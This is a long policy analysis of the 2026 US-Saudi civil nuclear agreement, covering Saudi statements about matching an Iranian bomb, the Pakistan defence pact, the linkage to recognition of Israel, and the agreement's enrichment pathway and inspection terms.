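The missile purchase is weak evidence of a nuclear plan. It came a year before the kingdom joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and long before Iran had a working enrichment plant. Saudi Arabia also has an obvious conventional use for missiles, because it faces attacks from Iran and Iranian-backed groups. The Congressional Research Service cites researchers who attributed more than 1,200 missile and rocket attacks to them between February and May 2026.

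In the summer of 2020, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed Western officials, described a mill near al-Ula in the north-west for making yellowcake, the concentrated ore that is later converted into gas for centrifuges. A few days later the New York Times reported suspicions about a second site near Riyadh. Stewart and colleagues write that this site was suspected to be for conversion. Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia May Be Building Uranium Facility* cautions that it was unclear how confident American analysts were about the second site. Saudi Arabia denied the first report and declined to comment on the second.

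Even if both reports were accurate, Saudi Arabia would have no way to make bomb material. A country that wanted to sell uranium or make reactor fuel would also build a mill and a conversion plant. Hiding them would be suspicious, but even the Arms Control Association, which has good reason to cite a treaty violation, knows of no evidence of one.

So the kingdom could not "follow suit" quickly on its own. Pakistan, working from stolen centrifuge designs, took about a decade to get from its first enrichment work to a usable weapon. Saudi Arabia has more money than Pakistan had, but it would start with less expertise and under much closer scrutiny.

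History also gives some reason to doubt the threat. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, observes that "reactive proliferation", building a bomb because a rival has one, has been rare. Restraint, hedging and other forms of deterrence have been far more common. Pakistan did follow India, but Egypt did not follow Israel, and neither South Korea nor Japan has followed North Korea. South Korea and Japan are weaker evidence about what Saudi Arabia would do, because they have treaties that place them under American nuclear protection and Saudi Arabia does not.

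### How Washington weighed the threats

Before a 123 agreement can take effect, the president must send Congress a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement explaining how the agreement meets the legal criteria. The unclassified statement on Saudi Arabia, submitted in August 2026, acknowledges the crown prince's "concerning public statements" about matching an Iranian weapon. It also says that the kingdom "has repeatedly reaffirmed its commitment" to peaceful nuclear energy and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the agreement contains strong non-proliferation terms. It reports the Saudi responses about the two suspected sites, and says that the kingdom lacks comprehensive controls on exports and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

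This account of the document comes from the Arms Control Association, which objects that the statement gives no good reason to believe the Saudi reassurances over the Saudi threats and does not adequately explain why Riyadh refuses the Additional Protocol. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank that seldom agrees with arms controllers, also found that the administration had not adequately addressed proliferation concerns. The objection about the reassurances is a good one. A government can be sincerely committed to the treaty today and still intend to leave it if Iran gets a bomb, so repeating the commitment does not settle what Saudi Arabia would do then.

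A classified assessment sent to Congress at the same time concluded that Saudi Arabia had not ruled out developing nuclear weapons, the Washington Post reported in September 2026. According to the summary in Prokerala's *US intel flags Saudi nuclear weapons option* (2026), the State Department responded that the United States "does not and will not support a Saudi nuclear weapon program". The Saudi government did not answer questions about the assessment but pointed to its energy minister's earlier promise that the programme would be peaceful.

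The reported conclusion adds little. The crown prince had already promised on television to match an Iranian bomb, so he had clearly not ruled one out. Evidence that Saudi Arabia was preparing to build a weapon would matter much more, but the assessment remains secret.

### The defence pact with Pakistan

Saudi Arabia might not need to build a bomb if a nuclear-armed ally protected it. On 17 September 2025 the crown prince and Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, signed a mutual defence agreement in Riyadh. The two governments said in a joint statement that they would treat aggression against either country as aggression against both. Pakistan is the only Muslim-majority country with nuclear weapons, and people had long speculated that Saudi money helped pay for them.

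The statement did not mention nuclear weapons, and officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the pact covered them. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, suggested on television that his country would make its capabilities available to Saudi Arabia under the pact, but he told Reuters that nuclear weapons were not "on the radar". When Reuters asked a senior Saudi official whether Pakistan was now obliged to provide a nuclear umbrella, the official said only that the pact covered all military means.

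The legal position depends on what Pakistan has promised. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would not stop Pakistan from threatening to retaliate on Saudi Arabia's behalf, which is roughly what the United States does for Japan. But Saudi Arabia would break the treaty if it took possession or control of a Pakistani warhead. Pakistan has never signed the treaty, so that prohibition binds only Saudi Arabia.

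There are good reasons to doubt that Pakistan has made a firm nuclear promise to Saudi Arabia. It built its arsenal to deter India, and it shares a long border with Iran. A public guarantee could draw it into a conflict with Iran and damage its relations with Washington. Ambiguity does both governments little harm by comparison. Iran has to consider that Pakistan might respond, even though Pakistan has not committed to doing so.

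The pact did not prevent conventional missile and rocket strikes on Saudi Arabia in 2026, which suggests that Saudi leaders cannot treat it as a complete substitute for American protection. The strikes do not show whether Pakistan would offer nuclear protection, because governments usually reserve nuclear threats for dangers to a country's survival. If Saudi leaders came to believe in a Pakistani nuclear guarantee, they would have less need for a bomb of their own, and their threat to match Iran would probably be less likely to lead to a Saudi weapons programme.

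### Is the threat a bargaining tool?

Some scholars think states can gain from nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb, without ever building one. The political scientist Tristan Volpe developed this argument in *Leveraging Latency* (2023). A government with nuclear latency can demand concessions, such as a security guarantee or economic help, in return for not building a weapon. This works only if the other side believes the government would go ahead if its demands were refused and stop if they were met.

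As a country gains nuclear technology, its threat to build a bomb becomes more believable and its promise of restraint less so. A country with no enrichment plant can promise restraint convincingly, but few people will take its threat seriously. Once a country is on the verge of a bomb, others may doubt that any offer would make it stop. Volpe therefore expects leverage to be greatest somewhere in between.

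The United States gave up its demand for a ban, even though on this theory Saudi Arabia should have had little leverage because it had so little technology. Washington may have conceded because it had other aims, such as selling reactors, competing with Russia and China, and securing Saudi recognition of Israel. Saudi Arabia may also have had leverage because it was free to acquire the technology later, and the United States wanted it to sign away that freedom. The first explanation probably accounts for more, since the American concessions came when Washington wanted other things from Riyadh.

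All three men made the threat to build a bomb depend on Iran's behaviour. None said that the kingdom would build one unless the United States gave it something, so these statements also differ from the form the theory describes. As bargaining, they press Washington to stop Iran, and only indirectly to help Saudi Arabia. The timing fits this purpose. The CBS interview came two months before Trump left the 2015 deal, and the 2022 remark came when talks to revive it had stalled. Saab (2023), in *Key takeaways from Mohammed bin Salman’s Fox interview*, thought the crown prince's aim on Fox was to speak directly to the American public, and found his remarks quite familiar.

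On the plain reading, Saudi leaders mean what they say about matching Iran. They have said much the same thing for years, and the Stimson Center traces the position to Prince Turki in 2011, before formal nuclear talks with the United States began. They also have a clear motive, because Iran is a much larger country and has since attacked them. A government that intended to match Iran would want Washington to know, so speaking to an American audience is not evidence that they are insincere.

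Saudi conduct supports parts of both readings. Refusing the Additional Protocol fits a government that wants to keep a weapons option. But a government in a hurry to get that option would probably not have spent more than a decade asking the United States, of all suppliers, for help. Most likely, Saudi leaders would want a bomb if Iran had one, have not decided to build one, and find it useful to remind Washington that they might. The best test would be to offer Riyadh a binding American defence guarantee in exchange for a permanent ban on enrichment. If it accepted, that would suggest it valued the option mainly for what it could get in return.

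An enrichment plant on Saudi soil would make the threat more dangerous and more useful to Riyadh. The Arms Control Association urges Congress to ask whether Riyadh would then use the threat to extract further security guarantees. An American-run plant would limit this as long as the Americans kept control of it.

### What the 2026 war changed

Iran attacked Saudi Arabia directly during its war with the United States and Israel. In March 2026, after Iranian ballistic missiles targeted Riyadh, Prince Faisal threatened conventional military action. He said that the kingdom reserved the right to act militarily and that any trust in Tehran had been shattered, as Reuters reported in The Express Tribune (2026).

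By June the Saudi foreign minister was talking mainly about inspections. Washington and Tehran had agreed on a memorandum to end the war and open wider talks, though either could still walk away. He told a conference in Vienna that verification would matter most, "beyond the actual commitments" on enrichment and nuclear material (Murphy, 2026, *Verification is key in US-Iran nuclear talks, Saudi foreign minister says*). He also wanted any civilian nuclear programme in Iran to pose no risk to its neighbours, and complained that the 2015 deal had ignored the region's other concerns (Arab News, 2026, *Saudi FM says Iran’s attacks on the GCC resulted in a significant*). Neither article mentions him repeating the threat to match an Iranian bomb.

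His emphasis on verification sits awkwardly with his own government's refusal of the Additional Protocol.

The damage to Iran's programme should make the Saudi condition harder to meet, because Iran needs working equipment to finish a weapon. But the damage has also made it harder to tell how close Iran is to a bomb. Iran still had its highly enriched uranium in June, when a senior Iranian official told Reuters that Tehran had agreed in principle to dilute it. In September the UN's nuclear watchdog described the programme's status as unclear, according to a headline in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/3/26* (2026). Arab News' *Trump rules out nuclear attack on Iran* (2026) reported that in mid-October Trump was considering a strike on Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near the Natanz enrichment plant. Saudi Arabia might therefore have to rely on disputed intelligence to decide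 whether Iran had a bomb. The attacks may also have given Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want one.

The war also gave Saudi Arabia more reason to look after its own security. Even before the war, Ifri (2025), a French research institute, described Saudi doubts about American reliability and attempts to hedge by moving closer to China. By August 2026 the war had strained relations between Riyadh and Washington, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress for review* (2026).

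The Saudi argument for equal enrichment depends more on the terms of any settlement with Iran than on the damage. If Iran keeps a capped programme, Saudi Arabia can again ask why it should have less. If Iran gives up enrichment, the kingdom loses its best example of unequal treatment, and a plant on its soil could make it the only Middle Eastern state that enriches openly. Iranian negotiators can also argue for equal treatment, because the United States signed an agreement in July that could lead to Saudi enrichment. They can ask why Iran should accept a ban that Washington no longer demands of Riyadh.

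## How did recognition of Israel become part of the nuclear bargain?

Saudi Arabia and the United States had negotiated over nuclear cooperation for about ten years before recognition of Israel entered the talks. Late in 2022, Saudi officials began telling American visitors what they would want in return for recognising Israel, including help with a nuclear programme. Washington later negotiated the nuclear agreement separately from recognition and signed it, but President Trump then said it would take effect only if Riyadh recognised Israel. By early December 2026, the kingdom had a signed nuclear agreement and a new defence agreement with the United States but still did not recognise Israel.

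### The Saudi offer

The Abraham Accords, which began in 2020, established relations between Israel and several Arab states, including the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco. Saudi Arabia did not join, although it opened its airspace to Israeli airliners. In October 2022 a delegation from the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a pro-Israel think tank, spent a week in the kingdom. *Inside Saudi Arabia* (Satloff and Schenker, 2022) reports that a "very senior Saudi official" surprised the visitors by setting out his conditions for recognizing Israel.

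By March 2023 Saudi Arabia's conditions for normalising relations with Israel were public. It wanted security guarantees, help with a civilian nuclear programme and fewer restrictions on American arms sales, according to Deccan Herald's *Saudi Arabia offers its price to normalise relations with Israel*. In August, Lidor's *Minister says Israel may be open to Saudi uranium enrichment* gave a more specific list: a defence alliance, advanced weapons such as the THAAD missile-defence system, and American backing for nuclear power. Saudi officials reportedly wanted that backing to include an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia.

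The United States was to provide all of this, although the recognition would go to Israel. Saab (2023), in *Why Washington should say no to Riyadh*, called this odd because Washington normally gives formal defence commitments only to treaty allies. Senator Chris Murphy objected that the American relationship with Saudi Arabia "should not run through Israel". Riyadh probably looked to Washington because Israel had little to offer. Analysts quoted in the Deccan Herald article said that Riyadh could already get Israeli intelligence and spyware discreetly. Recognition would also be unpopular in Saudi Arabia, where 76 percent of respondents to a November 2022 poll had negative views of the Accords.

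Some observers doubted the offer was serious. Relations with the Biden administration were poor after a Saudi-backed cut in oil production, and the Saudi researcher Abdulaziz Alghashian thought the list might be a "rhetorical move", meant to have Biden blamed for refusing something Israel badly wanted. But Saudi officials kept negotiating well into 2024, which suggests the offer was more than a gesture.

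Davenport suggests that Riyadh may also have put nuclear cooperation on the list to win Israeli support for its nuclear plans. An Israeli government would find it harder to campaign against a Saudi enrichment plant if the same agreement included Saudi recognition of Israel.

### What Washington wanted

The Biden administration called Saudi recognition of Israel an American national security interest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Saudi Agreements and Normalization with Israel* (2024), the administration also wanted to remain the kingdom's preferred security partner as Riyadh weighed its ties with China and Russia. Lidor reports that Washington wanted the kingdom to reduce its economic and military ties with both countries and to strengthen the truce in Yemen.

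In June 2024 unnamed officials said that the United States and Saudi Arabia were drafting a defence treaty modelled on the 1960 treaty between the United States and Japan. Under such a treaty, Saudi Arabia would give American forces lasting but conditional access to its territory. The United States would treat an attack on Saudi Arabia as dangerous to its own security and respond according to its constitution. This would not oblige it to use force, although many people would expect it to. The American ambassador said that Saudi leaders wanted Congress to endorse any such commitment so that it would outlast the president who made it.

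American officials feared that enrichment would bring Saudi Arabia closer to a bomb. According to Brookings, the Biden administration regarded transferring enrichment technology as a red line, so any plant would have had to be staffed only by Americans. Brookings also thought that tying the nuclear agreement to Saudi recognition of Israel would help it in Congress, because recognition had wide support in both parties. The United States therefore had its own reason to keep the two issues together.

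### Israel's divided reaction

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had campaigned against the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran partly because it let Iran enrich uranium, but in 2023 he was willing to consider enrichment in Saudi Arabia. *Saudi Uranium Enrichment Floated Under Possible Israel Deal* (Nissenbaum and Lieber, 2023) reported that Israeli officials were quietly working with the Biden administration on a plant that Americans would run.

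His close adviser Ron Dermer argued for flexibility in a television interview that August. Asked whether Israel would accept Saudi enrichment, he said "the devil is in the details". He argued that the Saudis could ask China or France "tomorrow" for a nuclear programme with enrichment, so Israel had to compare an American-supervised programme with the likely alternative. He also expected other Arab and Muslim countries to follow if Saudi Arabia made peace (Schifrin and Cebrián Aranda, *Israeli minister Ron Dermer discusses potential diplomatic deal with Saudi Arabia*).

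Dermer was right that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would allow the Saudis to ask for an enrichment plant, but he probably overstated how easily they could get one. Brookings knows of no transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country that lacked it since the black-market network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan collapsed about twenty years earlier. China might have made an exception for a customer as rich as Saudi Arabia, but there was no public sign that it had offered to.

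Netanyahu's office played down the interview, but a source close to him told Israeli television that Israel did not rule out Saudi enrichment. The source said Israel first wanted to know how closely the Americans would monitor it and what Israel's "insurance policy" would be. The national security adviser, Tzachi Hanegbi, had said in July that a civilian Saudi programme did not need Israeli approval.

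The opposition leader, Yair Lapid, rejected "any level of enrichment" and argued that Israel could reach an agreement with Riyadh without it. Meir Ben-Shabbat, a former national security adviser to Netanyahu, warned that other countries in the region would want enrichment too. Yoel Guzansky, a former Israeli security official, thought "perhaps the price of peace here is too high". Neither camp wanted a Saudi bomb, but they disagreed about whether American control of an enrichment plant would last and how much risk Saudi recognition was worth.

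### The Gaza war and the statehood condition

Saudi Arabia has made recognition of Israel conditional on Palestinian statehood since at least 2002, when it sponsored the Arab Peace Initiative. The plan offered Arab recognition after a full peace agreement and the creation of a Palestinian state with its capital in East Jerusalem. In 2023 it was unclear which of these terms Riyadh still insisted on. The Congressional Research Service notes that Saudi leaders spoke variously of "hope", "dignity", "a state" and "a pathway" for the Palestinians. In September the crown prince declined to give specific terms and said he hoped for a result that would "ease the life of the Palestinians". Netanyahu had dismissed the Palestinian issue in August as a "check box" compared with the other Saudi demands, according to FDD (2023).

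Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and the war in Gaza halted the talks for several months. Guzansky (2025), in *Changes in the Saudi Position on Normalization with Israel*, attributes the earlier Saudi flexibility partly to the relative calm in the Palestinian territories before the war. On 7 February 2024 the Saudi government announced that it would not establish relations with Israel unless an independent Palestinian state was "recognized on the 1967 borders with East Jerusalem as its capital" and Israel ended its offensive in Gaza and withdrew its forces.

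This was much firmer than the crown prince's language five months earlier, but it left room for negotiation. The statement did not specify who had to recognise the state. Saudi officials also kept speaking of an "irreversible" path towards two states, which is a weaker condition than a state that already exists. By July 2026 they were asking the Israeli government to agree to an "irreversible and time-bound path", according to Axios' *Saudi Arabia nuclear deal hinges on Israel pact, Trump says* (2026). Israel would not accept even that, because its government opposed Palestinian statehood altogether.

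Talks between Washington and Riyadh resumed in early 2024 despite the war. In May a State Department spokesperson said both governments had been clear that it was "a package deal", combining bilateral agreements with a path to two states. Biden officials said the bilateral agreements were nearly complete. But the package depended on a concession that Israel did not make, and the administration left office without concluding the deal.

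### Defence and nuclear terms without recognition

The Trump administration negotiated the nuclear agreement separately and completed the talks in November 2025, though Saudi Arabia had made no move towards recognising Israel. The Arms Control Association says the breakthrough came because the administration backed down on non-proliferation terms.

Trump still wanted countries in the region to recognize Israel. A few weeks after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, he wrote that it was "very important to me that all Middle Eastern Countries join the Abraham Accords", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump calls on all Middle Eastern countries to join Abraham Accords*. But he did not delay completing the nuclear talks until they joined.

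He also gave the kingdom much of what it had wanted on defence. The White House said the two governments signed a Strategic Defense Agreement during the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025, according to SceneNow's *Saudi Arabia & United States Sign Civil Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. The visit also covered access to American AI chips and, according to Al-Monitor's *US, Saudi Arabia sign landmark nuclear power agreement* (2026), the sale of F-35 fighters.

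The F-35 promise affected Israel directly. American law requires the executive branch to certify that arms sales in the Middle East do not erode Israel's military advantage over its neighbours, and Israeli governments have at times opposed sales to Saudi Arabia to protect that advantage. In 2023 Israel could have expected recognition in return for accepting such a sale.

The defence agreement was probably worth less to Riyadh than the treaty the Biden administration had discussed. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so it is harder to obtain but more likely to survive a change of president. Saudi leaders accepted less than they wanted if they were still seeking the support of Congress.

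### Trump's condition

Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the nuclear agreement on 20 July 2026, and Prince Abdulaziz did so on 22 July (Davenport, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, 2026). Neither government mentioned Israel when announcing the agreement that day (AP, *Trump adds new condition to Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). On 23 July Trump wrote on social media that the agreement would be approved but was "totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining" the Abraham Accords.

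Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, denied that the condition was new. She said Trump had raised the Accords with the Saudis in "numerous conversations" and that without them "the deal is off" (Kemp, 2026, *Trump stuns Saudis by pinning nuclear deal to Israel ties*). She also said the agreement was still being finalised and suggested that the condition could be added.

Trump may well have told the Saudis that he wanted them to join the Accords, but good evidence suggests he had not made it a condition of this agreement. The signed text contains no such condition. Davenport reports that Trump formally approved the agreement on 16 July, a week before his post. *Your Weekly Guide* (Middle East Institute, NUS, 2026) reports that the condition surprised his own nuclear negotiators. Leavitt acknowledged that Trump had not spoken to Saudi leaders before posting it.

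Trump's post also answered a criticism made as soon as the agreement was announced. Israeli security officials were alarmed by the prospect of enrichment, and i24NEWS's *Israeli officials concerned over US-Saudi nuclear agreement* noted that Riyadh would get one of its main demands without recognising Israel. Lapid called the agreement "a total failure of Netanyahu's". The economy minister, Nir Barkat, was more relaxed and said that Israel could "manage" a peaceful Saudi programme, according to NPR's *Trump says Saudi Arabia's nuclear deal hinges on the kingdom normalizing Israel* (2026). Netanyahu had not commented on the agreement, and he did not mention it when he welcomed the idea of Saudi Arabia joining the Accords an hour after Trump's post.

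Saudi officials have not answered Trump in public. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (AGSI, 2026) says they have avoided disputing his statements and talked instead about the business the agreement offers American companies. They seem to have been less accommodating in private. *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (Gavito, 2026) reports that Saudi sources rejected the link because the two governments had already finalised the agreement without it. Public silence suits Riyadh because refusing might provoke Trump into cancelling the agreement, while accepting would mean abandoning its position on Palestinian statehood.

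### Could the condition still stop the agreement?

The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August without adding the condition that Saudi Arabia establish relations with Israel. The next day an official told Reuters that the agreement would still take effect only if the kingdom did so (Gardner, 2026, *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress*). The White House still held that position on 8 December, when WGAU's *Senate vote will test support for Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that the agreement was expected to enter into force on 14 December.

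The agreement does not take effect automatically on that date, even if Congress does nothing. The two governments must first exchange diplomatic notes stating that they have met the requirements for it to take effect. Trump can therefore block the agreement by withholding the American note, and he does not need a clause in the text to do so. He can also drop the condition at any time without asking Congress or Saudi Arabia to change anything.

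The administration submitted the text unchanged, which suggests that it wanted to keep both options open. If it had been determined to enforce the condition, it could have tried to reopen the agreement in July, as Leavitt had hinted. But that would have risked a public Saudi refusal, so the unchanged text does not prove that the threat is empty.

A delay would put little pressure on Saudi Arabia at first. The kingdom has not chosen a reactor builder and does not expect nuclear power until the 2030s, so it can wait some months. American companies would lose business meanwhile, and if the delay dragged on, Riyadh might turn to one of its other bidders. H. A. Hellyer of RUSI, the British defence institute, told Kemp that a complete Saudi reversal on Israel was "quite dubious".

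### What Riyadh traded and what it held

Saudi Arabia has since received, in some form, most of the benefits it sought in 2023, but it has not recognized Israel, which was the main concession expected of it.

| Issue | In the 2023–24 talks | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | A treaty commitment, possibly on the Japanese model | A Strategic Defense Agreement |
| Arms | Fewer restrictions and more advanced systems | F-35 sale promised |
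| Nuclear cooperation | An agreement that included enrichment | Agreement signed, with a possible path to enrichment; not yet in force |
| Palestinian statehood | Terms vague until the war, then explicit | No Israeli commitment |
| Recognition of Israel | Offered in return for the rest | Not given |

Saudi Arabia was flexible about the form and timing of what it received, accepting a defence agreement instead of the treaty and a nuclear agreement that leaves enrichment to be decided later. It still refused to renounce enrichment permanently or to recognise Israel without progress on Palestinian statehood.

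Offering to recognize Israel helped Saudi Arabia in the nuclear talks because it gave Washington more to gain from making a nuclear concession. Before 2023, the United States was asking Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment in return for reactors. Once recognition was on offer, American officials began discussing an enrichment plant in the kingdom. Brookings describes the 2023 nuclear talks as part of the effort to meet Saudi conditions for recognition.

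The link hurt Riyadh too, because it made the nuclear agreement depend on Israeli politics and the war in Gaza. Saudi Arabia received none of the package's main parts while the issues were tied together. It gained most in 2025, when the Trump administration stopped making the nuclear agreement wait for recognition of Israel but kept the new American openness to enrichment.

In an analysis for the liberal pro-Israel group J Street, Gavito reports the critics' view that the United States gave away this leverage for little more than a repaired relationship with the kingdom. She accepts that the agreement removes an important source of leverage, but calls it a strategic gamble. She thinks Washington hopes to keep its influence over the Saudi programme, counter Russia and China in the Gulf, and reassure its allies there during the war with Iran. The war may explain when the agreement was signed,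 but the United States made its main concessions in November 2025, before the war began. Commercial motives and competition with China and Russia explain those concessions better.

### Who linked the issues?

Washington did much to link the nuclear talks to recognition of Israel and later to separate them, so Saudi bargaining skill doesn't explain all of it. Formal talks began in 2012 and for a decade were about reactors, inspections and enrichment, although Axios describes them as having begun under Biden as part of a wider deal with Israel. Expanding the Abraham Accords was an American goal. Washington went ahead without recognition in 2025, and Trump restored the link in July 2026.

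This reading leaves out two Saudi decisions. Saudi officials asked for nuclear cooperation in 2022, apparently before the Biden administration offered it as a reward for recognition. They also pulled back from recognition during the Gaza war, as The Jerusalem Post (2026) notes, which left Washington to choose between a nuclear agreement without recognition and no agreement.

The two governments also understood the link differently. Riyadh wanted nuclear cooperation whether or not it recognised Israel, and offered recognition as a possible addition if the United States gave enough in return. Trump has made recognition a requirement for that cooperation. Saudi Arabia gained from its offer, and has so far responded to Trump's requirement by waiting. If Trump sends the diplomatic note without Saudi recognition, Riyadh will have good reason to treat future American conditions of this kind as temporary.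 If he withholds it for years, Riyadh will have to decide how much it values an American nuclear programme.

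## What does the 2026 agreement give Saudi Arabia, and what did Riyadh concede?

The 2026 agreement makes uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia possible but does not guarantee the kingdom a plant. Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement only after a two-year joint study, and only if the United States agrees in writing. The kingdom did not have to renounce enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol, the two American conditions that most delayed the talks. In return, it accepted the study and the consent requirement, along with some extra inspection and a preference for suppliers that both governments approve.

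President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026, and the text is public as House Document 119-191. AGSI gives the date as 24 July, but i24NEWS reports that Trump sent his letter to the Speaker of the House on 24 August. The package also contained the bilateral safeguards agreement, which sets out extra inspections, and an unclassified assessment of the proliferation risks. Congress also received a classified assessment and two confidential side letters, so most but not all of the bargain is public.

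### The path to enrichment, step by step

The Arms Control Association, which opposes the agreement, has published a detailed analysis of the enrichment terms with quotations from the text. The path has five steps:

1. A "Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study" begins as soon as the agreement takes effect and lasts two years. The two governments look for suitable ways to enrich uranium, including technologies that the United States might develop further at home and later deploy in Saudi Arabia. They have to consider the proliferation risks and the IAEA's ability to inspect such a plant.
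2. Once the study is complete, uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing". This means uranium that the United States supplied or that American-supplied equipment produced.
3. The two governments consult on whether to transfer sensitive facilities or technology, and on the domestic approvals this would need. They also have to develop "arrangements and procedures" for any enrichment.
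4. Enrichment starts with a cap of 5 percent uranium-235, enough for most power reactors.
5. The cap can rise to 20 percent only after another joint study, which would examine the risks and uses of enrichment at that level.

The agreement does not require the United States to approve enrichment, whatever the first study concludes, or to supply a plant. It also excludes the transfer of certain secret data, such as centrifuge designs, and does not specify which enrichment technology the United States might provide.

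Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires American consent in every such agreement, but most agreements do not set out a procedure for giving it. The Saudi agreement describes in detail how consent might come about. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, calls these terms "gratuitous for a state with a nascent nuclear program".

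That procedure could make it harder for the United States to refuse. If the study favoured a plant and Washington still said no, Saudi officials could complain that the offer had never been serious. They would have no legal claim to a plant, but they would have a better diplomatic argument than in 2018, when the United States was asking for a complete ban.

The outcome may depend on how the two governments frame the study. Menton finds it hard to imagine an honest study concluding that enrichment in Saudi Arabia currently makes commercial or security sense. Most countries have found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it, and Iran could attack a Saudi plant. But the text allows officials to explore "options to support the long-term commercial feasibility" of enrichment in both countries. Officials looking for such options might recommend subsidies or guaranteed customers for a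 plant that neutral reviewers would advise against building. The Arms Control Association wants Congress to ask who will conduct the study, how they will decide and whether they have conflicts of interest.

The text does not specify what happens if the study finds no case for enrichment. Saudi Arabia would still need American consent to enrich uranium covered by the agreement, but that requirement does not apply to Saudi uranium enriched in non-American machines.

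### The side letters and the press reports

Two of the most widely reported terms do not appear in the public text. The first would make any plant a black box, closed to Saudi personnel. FDD notes that the agreement contains no such limits and that the governments would probably have to negotiate them separately, "if at all". The ban on transferring centrifuge designs is consistent with a black-box plant, because Saudi engineers could hardly run the machines without that information, but it does not require one.

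The second is a ten-year waiting period. According to the Wall Street Journal, if the study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could enrich on its own or with another supplier after ten years. The Arms Control Association thinks one of the side letters may contain these terms, but the letters remain classified.

If the report is accurate, the waiting period is a Saudi concession as well as a gain. A promise to wait ten years would restrict Saudi Arabia more than the public non-proliferation terms do, because neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the published consent right would stop the kingdom from building its own plant under safeguards. The promise would resemble the moratorium that Brookings proposed in 2023, except that Saudi Arabia could decide alone what to do when the ten years ended. The Arms Control Association expects that the extra inspections negotiated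 by the United States would not apply to an independent plant, though the kingdom's basic safeguards agreement would.

A black-box plant would slow the spread of technology to Saudi Arabia but not entirely prevent it. Information could leak during the joint study, or when the plant's operators answered questions from the Saudi nuclear regulator. The kingdom would also need some information about the plant for its declarations to the IAEA. If relations with Washington broke down, a Saudi government could seize the plant, although it might struggle to maintain machines it had never been allowed to study. The United States has never provided enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons, even in this form, so no American example shows how well such protections would work.

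One of the side letters reportedly details a preference for American suppliers, which the administration has presented as one of the agreement's main benefits. In a November 2026 brief urging senators to vote against the agreement, the Arms Control Association cites press reporting that the kingdom could still use non-American companies if they offered better terms. Menton wants Congress to ask how long any exclusive arrangement lasts and whether Riyadh expects enrichment in return. If Saudi officials think buying American reactors will earn the kingdom an enrichment plant, and American officials think the two are unrelated, the Saudis could reasonably feel cheated.

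### Trump's promise of no enrichment

After the signing, Trump posted, "There will be no enrichment of material!" He added that the United States did not oppose "Civil (Non-Enriched) Nuclear Facilities". But the agreement he sent to Congress "establishes a potential future pathway to cooperation on uranium enrichment" in both countries, with caps and procedures. AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby in Washington, concludes in its memo *Congress Must Carefully Review U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026) that the agreement meets neither Trump's promise of no enrichment nor his assurance of the highest inspection standards.

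Trump's statement misdescribes the agreement, but he could make it true in practice for most of his term, because no covered uranium can be enriched during the study and he can withhold consent afterwards. Energy Secretary Chris Wright was more careful, saying at a press conference that there was "no reason in the near term to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia" because the kingdom did not yet have a reactor. His position is compatible with the agreement and leaves room for a plant later.

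The promise will probably not outlast Trump's presidency. If the agreement takes effect on schedule in mid-December 2026, the two-year study will end in December 2028, about a month before the next president takes office. Trump or his successor could then approve enrichment without changing the agreement, although supplying a plant would require further approvals. To last longer, the promise would have had to be in the agreement's text, as it is in the Emirati agreement.

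Some early reporting made the opposite mistake and overstated what the agreement allows. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in July that the agreement "would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium and reprocess nuclear waste", but the kingdom needs American consent to do either with material covered by the agreement.

### Extra inspections at covered sites

The new bilateral safeguards agreement adds to the kingdom's existing IAEA safeguards at "covered sites", where Saudi Arabia carries out nuclear work under its agreement with the United States. Any enrichment, conversion, reprocessing or fuel fabrication under that agreement, and the related research, must take place at such a site.

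The IAEA would carry out the inspections. Saudi Arabia would have 180 days to give the agency a list of covered sites, with a description of each building and its contents, and would have to update this information every year. It would also declare its nuclear imports from the United States, its exports of covered material and a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. Inspectors could visit a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice if they were already at the site. They could take environmental samples there, which can reveal traces of unreported nuclear work.

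These powers are useful because an operator with 24 hours' warning would find it hard to remove all the evidence of enrichment above the permitted level. The IAEA would decide how often to visit, though it would have to keep visits "to the minimum consistent with the objective of the agreement". Rafael Grossi, its director general, described the arrangement as adding "layers of very stringent verification".

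The bilateral agreement's weakness is that it mainly helps inspectors watch places where Americans are already involved, while the Additional Protocol applies to a whole country.

| Inspection power | Bilateral safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Covered sites only | Nuclear-related sites throughout the country |
| Short-notice visits | Yes, at covered sites | Yes |
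| Centrifuge workshops without nuclear material | No access to Saudi research sites of this kind | Yes |
| Uranium mines and mills | Not where Saudi Arabia works alone | Yes |
| Environmental sampling | At specific locations | At specific locations and over wide areas |
| Access to undeclared places | No clear right; the governments consult the IAEA | The IAEA can seek access |

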